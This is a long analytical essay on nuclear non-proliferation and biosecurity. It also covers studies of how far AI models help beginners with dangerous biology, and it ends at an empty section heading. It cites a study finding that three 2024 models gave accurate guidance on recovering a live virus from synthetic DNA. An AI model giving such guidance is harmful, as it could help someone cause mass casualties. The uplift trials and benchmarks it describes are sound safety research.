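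The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares more, including nuclear-related work that involves no nuclear material, and lets inspectors visit places outside its declared facilities at short notice. The agency then tries to judge whether the state has any undeclared material, as well as whether declared material is missing. The agency also began to use satellite images, published information and intelligence from member states. Russia has objected to the use of intelligence, arguing that Western governments could use it to mislead the agency and justify an attack. That argument gained some support after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

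The protocol is voluntary. By 2014, according to Acton, 118 of the treaty's 184 non-nuclear members had it in force. Eleven of the rest, including Iran and Syria, had significant nuclear activities. Even with the extra powers the protocol gives them, inspectors still have great difficulty finding small centrifuge plants, and Acton thinks detecting these plants is almost certainly the IAEA's biggest technical challenge.

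### Rules for sellers

The NPT also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless the buyer accepts safeguards on the material. An informal committee of exporting states keeps a list of the items this rule covers. In 1974 India exploded a device whose plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters then formed a stricter body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members require most buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They also control exports of ordinary industrial goods that have nuclear uses.

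The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no legal power over its members. China agreed to supply Pakistan with reactors in breach of the group's guidelines, and the United States persuaded the other members to make an exception for India. Even the most successful arrangements depend on the exporter keeping secrets. France and the United States both run enrichment plants with centrifuges designed by Urenco, under terms that keep the design details from the operators.

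A supplier's power to set conditions also falls as rivals appear. For much of the Cold War, anyone who wanted a power reactor had to ask Washington or Moscow. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates made a binding agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and some members of Congress wanted to demand the same of every customer. The Obama administration refused, arguing that buyers would go to one of the other six countries that sell reactors, most of which ask for less. Acton finds this fairly persuasive. Reactors have therefore become a weak choke point, although enrichment technology is still much harder to buy.

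### Kennedy's forecast and the number today

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and he also spoke of as many as 25. He called this the "greatest possible danger and hazard". There were four nuclear powers then and there are nine now: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. *International Security*'s *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* puts the net increase since the end of the Cold War at zero, because one country acquired nuclear weapons and one gave them up.

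Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the difference is not simply the result of a bad prediction. But we cannot tell how much of it is due to control of the material.

Some evidence favours supply control. Every nuclear-armed state has had to make its own fissile material or get it from a close partner's plants. Libya wanted a weapon for decades and had plenty of oil money, but it never produced any highly enriched uranium.

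Fifteen countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants. Nine of them are the nuclear powers, and the other six, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil, have no nuclear weapons. Japan keeps between eight and nine tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, more than a thousand significant quantities, so a lack of material cannot be what keeps it from building nuclear weapons.

American protection is one obvious alternative explanation, and two French export deals of the 1970s allow a rough comparison. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan, but both sales collapsed under American pressure. South Korea had a strong reason to give in because it depended on American troops to deter the North, and it dropped its weapons programme. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, then watched India test a device, and had no comparable protector. It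 turned to enriching uranium instead, so losing the plant only delayed it from getting the bomb.

Security guarantees don't fully explain which countries built nuclear weapons either. Britain and France built theirs as members of NATO, under the American umbrella. Sweden explored a weapons programme and abandoned it while outside any alliance. Its leaders seem to have concluded that a bomb would make the country less safe, and neither export controls nor a formal guarantee accounts for this weak demand.

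Sanctions also discourage proliferation, though their effect is easy to underestimate. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of American sanctions deters governments that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. On this account, those that go ahead are the isolated regimes with least to lose, so sanctions look ineffective once imposed. The article supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with evidence from the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. It finds that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons.

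Supply control probably explains less of why so few countries have nuclear weapons than its prominence in nuclear policy suggests. Most countries never tried to build one, and several that had the ability chose not to. Supply control has mainly helped by making attempts slow and conspicuous, which gives allies and opponents time to change a government's mind, but it does little once they have run out of ways to do so.

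### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states can now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He attributes this to improvements in ordinary engineering everywhere. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret British and American government studies. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

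According to Nextgov's report on Kemp's article, *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Kemp found fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources that most developing countries could arguably now muster. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's article that puts the price of a plant able to supply one bomb a year at as little as $20 million. Such a plant would also be small and use little power, so inspectors and satellites could easily miss it.

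Kemp's price is far below Acton's estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars, but it covers only building a small plant, while Acton's also covers developing the technology, including the versions that fail. Neither cost would deter a determined government of moderate means.

If Kemp is right, fissile material meets only half the definition of a choke point. Every nuclear weapon needs it, but a state that can make its own has no supplier for others to control. He concludes that governments should do more to address the reasons states want the bomb, by reducing the threats they face and making the weapon a source of shame instead of status. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, took the argument seriously in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, though he noted that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to focus on supply or demand.

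The countries outsiders worried about most did not develop centrifuges alone, which counts against Kemp's claim that a few dozen competent engineers could develop one from scratch. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that did research for Urenco, and took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names home with him. He later ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If Kemp is right, those governments paid a great deal, and took a large risk of exposure, for help they did not need. In 2003 American and British intelligence tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya and had the ship diverted. Libya gave up its programme two months later.

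Kemp can answer that countries may buy foreign parts even when they could make their own. He also attributes Libya's failure to its political and bureaucratic institutions, since running a research programme is hard even if building a centrifuge is not. But doing without foreign parts makes the task harder still for a badly organised country, and Kemp concedes that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

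Acton accepts part of Kemp's case but draws a milder conclusion. He thinks tighter export controls after 1991 have almost certainly slowed the secret programmes discovered since then. Iran's history fits this view. It bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987 but did not enrich uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. War and shifting priorities may explain some of those nineteen years, but a technology that was easy to master should have taken less time.

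North Korea is harder for defenders of the system to explain away. It made its first plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so export rules had little effect. Inspectors discovered that its declarations were false, and the IAEA's board found it in breach more than a decade before its first nuclear test in 2006, but sanctions, an agreement and several rounds of talks failed to stop it. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant that surprised them, as one would expect from Kemp's argument.

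Kemp's argument concerns states. Most experts agree that a terrorist group could not make its own fissile material, so it would have to steal it or obtain it from someone who had it. Controlling the material can therefore still stop such groups, provided that its owners guard their stocks. The rules for guarding these stocks are weak. Governments have treated nuclear security as a domestic matter, and Acton describes a patchwork of mostly voluntary agreements with no formal verification. About 85 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is military, and the agreements cover almost none of this military material.

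### Iran after the bombing

In 2015 Iran accepted the strictest controls that any country had agreed to without first losing a war. It limited its centrifuges, its stock of uranium and the level of enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, and for the first time the IAEA monitored uranium mines and workshops making centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits and from 2021 enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent usual in weapons.

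Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). If all of it was at that level, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that the stock could yield up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month but have not seen it since the strikes.

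Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what became of the uranium. Unlike the plants, which are large and fixed, the whole stock weighs less than half as much as a small car. Iran told the IAEA about a fourth plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency admitted in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

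A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. The draft that American officials read to journalists required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran has refused to send the uranium abroad, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports. The sixty-day period for reaching a final agreement ended on 17 August without one.

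Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since June 2025, most recently in September. Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to give them access. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

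Iran may also leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. Only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. In September the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills by late November.

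Bombing has set back Iran's ability to produce more material, but it has also left outsiders knowing much less about the material Iran already had. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile depends on facts that nobody outside Iran can now check, including whether the uranium is still usable and whether Iran can rebuild in secret. Kemp's work gives reason to worry about rebuilding, because Iran's engineers have spent decades learning to make centrifuges.

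### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. Their latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats at the conference, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

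The treaty's obligations do not lapse when a conference fails, and inspectors went on working in nearly all member states, so Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, may have been too gloomy in calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 meetings also broke down over a single regional dispute, and thinks future conferences should not focus on such issues. But six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. An attack on inspected facilities could also weaken states' reasons for accepting inspectors, since a government may now wonder whether declaring a plant makes it safer or makes it a target.

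### Laser enrichment

Lasers might eventually make enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, as centrifuges did. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed the leading process, and General Electric bought the rights in 2006. General Electric's joint venture with Hitachi advertised that a laser plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, qualities that would also suit a secret programme.

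The technology has been hard to master so far. An American enrichment company abandoned an earlier laser programme in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. GE and Hitachi obtained a licence for a commercial plant in 2012 but never built it, and later sold their stake to Silex and the Canadian uranium company Cameco. The new owners' venture finished a large demonstration in 2025 and applied for a licence to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. If the plant makes money, other countries will know that the method is worth pursuing, even without learning how it works.

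No part of the US government assessed that risk before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the 2012 licence. The commission considered only whether the company could protect classified information. When the American Physical Society petitioned for a proliferation assessment of every new enrichment or reprocessing plant, the commission refused, saying the question was for Congress or the president. GE Hitachi wrote its own assessment, which Acton reports was seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

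## Gene editing: what became cheap and what remains hard

CRISPR has spread far faster than laser enrichment. It reached laboratories worldwide about three years after its first demonstration in 2012, because it needs no scarce material and works with equipment biologists already had. How much closer this has brought anyone to a biological weapon depends on several other steps and how much skill each requires.

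### From thousands of dollars to hundreds

Biologists could edit genomes before CRISPR, but the work was slow and expensive. Their main tools were two kinds of engineered protein, zinc-finger nucleases and, from about 2010, TALENs. A zinc-finger nuclease cost $5,000 or more, and a laboratory might wait months for one that worked. According to the Broad Institute's *Research Highlights*, CRISPR quickly overtook both in 2013.

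By 2015 the guide RNA for a CRISPR experiment could cost as little as $30. This figure, which people sometimes quote as the price of gene editing, excludes the cells, the chemicals and all other expenses. The cost of materials for a typical experiment fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds, and the time from weeks to days, but salaries and laboratory space cost as much as before.

Laboratories could also get the other components easily. Addgene, a non-profit repository in Massachusetts, stores DNA that scientists deposit and sends copies to other research organisations for a small fee. Ledford (2016) reported in *Riding the CRISPR Wave* that Addgene had sent out 60,000 CRISPR-related items in about three years. Addgene's director said the phone rang "within minutes of a hot paper publishing".

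Amateurs and students have also taken up genetic engineering. Genspace, a community laboratory where members of the public can do experiments, opened in Brooklyn in 2010, and by 2016 a hobbyist could buy a kit for editing harmless bacteria for about $150. The student competition iGEM, in which teams engineer organisms to do something new, began in 2004 with five teams. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) reports that it now attracts 7,500 students a year. Most of them work under supervision in university laboratories, though, and what they learn on bacteria doesn't carry over easily to every organism. Editing human embryos, as a Chinese scientist did to produce twins born in 2018, also requires a fertility clinic.

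### Reading and writing DNA

The price of reading DNA has fallen much further than the price of writing it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, roughly a 180,000-fold drop. Around 2000, companies charged $10 or more for each letter of a made-to-order gene. By the late 2010s some charged less than ten cents, so the price of a 1,500-letter gene fell from about $15,000 to less than $150. This hundredfold drop is smaller but matters more for misuse, because made-to-order DNA might replace a sample that an attacker could not obtain.

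Three virus reconstructions brought this possibility to politicians' attention. In 2002 a university team in New York State, funded by the Defense Department, announced that it had made poliovirus from DNA it had ordered, at a reported cost of about $300,000. Some members of Congress criticised the journal *Science* for publishing the work. In 2005 government and university scientists in the United States reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. That project has no widely quoted price, and it relied on a high-security federal laboratory. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the paper and supported publication. Bill Joy, who had warned about engineered organisms five years earlier, attacked the decision to release the virus's genome. In 2018 a Canadian university team, funded by a small drug company that wanted a new vaccine, published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative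 of smallpox. The DNA had cost about $100,000. Critics said the work made a return of smallpox more likely, and the team replied that nobody had seriously doubted such a reconstruction was possible.

The cost has fallen so far that money is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of work. The lower cost is weaker evidence that outsiders could do it, because all three teams consisted of experienced virologists, and the leader of the polio group had studied that virus for decades.

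### Who can do what

Gene editing, DNA synthesis and the making of biological weapons are very unequally spread.

| Capability | What it takes | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a genome | Bought-in components, ordinary laboratory equipment and some training; much more for animals or people | Biology departments in most countries; schools and hobbyists for harmless bacteria |
| Making DNA to order | A sequence and a payment for the customer; specialised machines and chemistry for the supplier | Laboratories almost everywhere can buy it; far fewer companies make long pieces |
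| Producing and delivering a harmful agent | A dangerous pathogen, different skills at each stage, and an organisation able to combine them | A small number of governments in the past; no private group has caused mass deaths |

Gene editing is diffuse. DNA synthesis is also widely used, but its supply is more concentrated, as was the case with leaded petrol, so it may be possible to control it through its suppliers. The third capability has stayed concentrated even though the first two have spread.

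Small groups can still do harm with biology. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. Harris is referring to much larger attacks when she calls pathogens hard to weaponise.

### Soviet anthrax and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Even this programme could not transfer weapons production to a new plant through good instructions alone. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years to produce a Russian institute's anthrax weapon, despite receiving detailed protocols and samples. The plant's staff could fill the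 gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant and to local conditions took three additional years of testing, and the result differed from the original. The plant that was to make the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the weapon's designers on site.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge cannot all be written down. Some of it is held by individual experts, who may not realise that something they do is essential. Some belongs to a team and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Once someone has the organism, making a weapon still involves several stages, each with its own specialists, and a failure at any stage can ruin the whole effort. Secrecy makes this harder because people in the programme cannot talk freely to one another or to outsiders.

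Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the usual example of a private group that failed with biological weapons. It had about ten thousand followers in Japan, assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and members with scientific training, including a former graduate student in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 it made several attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with either. Its anthrax was a nearly harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. The sect's attacks with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

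Aum is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it is a single case from thirty years ago and its leaders valued loyalty over competence. It also failed partly because it never obtained a dangerous strain, which depends on access as well as skill. Secrecy probably hindered it too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that in Aum, as in Iraq and the Soviet Union, the prospect of a police visit or an inspection could make people halt work and move equipment.

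The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, show what an individual can do with enough skill and access. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person carried out the attack, but he had decades of training and worked with the pathogen every day.

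### How long it takes to learn

Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes or keeping samples sterile, in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole protocol in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which a great many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022.

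The disagreement is mostly about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. If Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, the Soviet example overstates the difficulty, because Stepnogorsk had to produce a military weapon in industrial quantities. Anthrax also doesn't pass from person to person, whereas a contagious disease would spread without further work by the attacker. The Soviet trouble with smallpox, which is contagious, is some evidence against this argument, though that weapon was also meant for large-scale production. Degrees are also a poor measure of who could do this work, since many biology graduates have never handled a virus.

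Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than SecureBio. They argue that a motivated person can break a technical project into steps that can be put into words, citing the Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb in 2011. They also questioned three AI models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The bomb shows that an amateur can teach himself some difficult chemistry, but living organisms vary more than chemicals do. Even if the models' guidance was accurate, accurate instructions were not enough at Stepnogorsk.

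People who lack laboratory skills can also have someone or something else do the work. Contract laboratories run experiments for paying customers, and some let customers direct robots over the internet. In November 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its chemicals, and stepped in when equipment failed. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals.

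Automation therefore moves some of the skill from the customer to the laboratory's owner. Unskilled customers can do research more easily, but the owner could notice what they are doing. An attacker who wanted to avoid that risk would need the money and expertise to set up a private automated laboratory.

### AI models on paper

By early 2025 AI models were doing better than specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Harvard's Belfer Center considers help with laboratory troubleshooting the most immediate risk from AI in biology, because it could replace knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

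The models also help beginners with written work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those with only the internet. If one person in five had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, this would mean that a little over half succeeded with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a 2026 study in which beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

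### A trial with 153 beginners

Written tests can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work, and earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

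Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them biology or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. These tasks represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

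| Share who finished all three core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could plausibly explain that gap too. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly all the sessions. AI users also got further through the tasks, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74, which would mean AI was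 a hindrance, to 2.62.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the trial does make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for beginners working under these conditions.

The results from the group without AI give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of its members taught themselves to grow human cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That fits SecureBio's view of basic skills. But hardly anyone completed all three tasks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and had simplified the DNA assembly. Participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, a step that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley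 expects to account for much of the difficulty.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI, however, reports that in its own laboratory studies, beginners who interacted more with a model succeeded more often. It gives no sample sizes, and more determined beginners may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

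### Wrong advice and newer models

The trial's participants used the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. They had access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. All of these models are now more than a year old.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to see where the AI group had gone wrong. They found that many people in the DNA assembly task had a plan that could not have worked. The original analysis had made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, because it recorded that 56 people had requested the right pieces of DNA and only 12 had built the right product. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well. According to the notebooks, 27 people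 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used an unsuitable method. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

A computer can choose the pieces without any lab work, but the models often gave bad advice about which to choose. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger benefit. The 41 per cent could be too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, part of the apparent lack of manual skill was a lack of good advice, which better models can supply.

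The newest models still make mistakes when they plan this sort of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can design a complete experiment for assembling DNA. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an overall score of 30.6 per cent. On the 50 tasks that asked for a full protocol, it passed 27 per cent of the time, and 14 tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts at each. Few failures came from missing basic knowledge. Most were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check, but a beginner who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one would not. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a separate test of 100 tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, because everyday results are messier than the pictures in scientific papers.

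Evidence from people doing laboratory work is arriving more slowly than new AI models. The AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, by having beginners use them to plan how to reconstruct a virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but the trials are at an early stage.

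It may be more important to test people with some biology training than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. They are also already closer to being able to do harm. The 2025 trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a biology graduate.

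## How biology is regulated without one scarce material

Biology has no equivalent of fissile material. Most of the dangerous pathogens occur in nature, anyone with a living sample can grow more, and vaccine factories use the same equipment. Governments have instead built up many partial controls, each mostly in response to one of three harms: deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents, and changes to the DNA of future children.

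| Harm | Main instruments | Whom they bind | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological Weapons Convention, pathogen lists, export controls | Member governments; laboratories and exporters that handle listed items | Secret state programmes, since nobody inspects; anything not on a list |
| Laboratory accidents | Biosafety rules, conditions on research grants | In the United States, mainly institutions that take federal money; in Britain, all laboratories | Much privately funded American work |
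| Heritable human editing | National bans, medical licensing, professional norms | Clinics and scientists in each country | Countries with weak rules; scientists willing to hide their work |

Companies that make DNA to order add a further control when they screen what customers buy.

### Asilomar and a small profession

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have,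 and the other would add DNA from animal viruses.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow this moratorium. They agreed to lift it for most experiments if researchers took precautions in proportion to the risk, such as working in sealed rooms or using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976.

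No one is known to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another and shared materials. Stanley Cohen, whose Stanford laboratory supplied a ring of bacterial DNA that many of the experiments needed, asked recipients not to use it for the riskiest ones. Most of these scientists lived on public grants, had nothing to sell yet, and expected Congress to step in if they did nothing. The moratorium had lasted only seven months when the meeting began, so nobody had lost much.

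A larger profession with commercial rivals would have found restraint harder. The agreement also did nothing to restrain governments. The organisers kept weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then secretly setting up the organisation that would run much of its biological weapons programme.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapon, took effect a month after Asilomar. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, gives its membership as 189 countries. Members may not make or keep biological agents of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the treaty uses this test rather than a list of forbidden organisms, it covers organisms that nobody had imagined when it opened for signature in 1972. But the test also makes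 the ban hard to check. A vaccine laboratory may legally keep anthrax, so anyone who finds it there has to work out what it is for.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors and violated it for nearly two decades. Russia's president acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992.

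Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a biological weapons protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and its negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), where he compared biology with chemistry. He said the economics of production limit the number of plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and that such toxic and corrosive substances need recognisable equipment. Inspectors can visit each of these plants regularly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious for that reason alone.

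Almost any sizeable biological facility, by contrast, could switch to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and said it kept changing. Governments would have declared an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection. If there were, for example, 10,000 sites and 100 visits a year, inspectors would visit each site once a century on average. Most visits would also have been in the countries least likely to want such weapons, because those countries have most of the world's biotechnology. Mahley feared that inspectors would learn trade secrets and details of American biodefence without finding anything useful elsewhere.

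*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official who said the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote at the time that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" it. Another obstacle was that some delegations wanted export-control groups to dissolve once the protocol took effect. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the treaty's review conference broke up in uproar, according to *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*.

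Mahley's figures are a strong argument against routine visits but a weaker one against investigating a particular suspicion. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq traced purchases of roughly 40 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological programme. Something like nuclear material accounting can therefore work in biology when a programme is large and inspectors know where to look. The inspectors also had unusually wide powers in Iraq, which had just lost a war, and a small programme would have been much harder to find.

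Members are now trying again, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the group's August session. Delegations made progress on a proposed body to review new science but remained divided over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some want easier access, while others insist on their right to refuse. Members were already having largely the same dispute over export controls in 2001. The group has five negotiating days left for its seven topics, one of which is verification, so inspections still look a long way off.

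### Lists of pathogens

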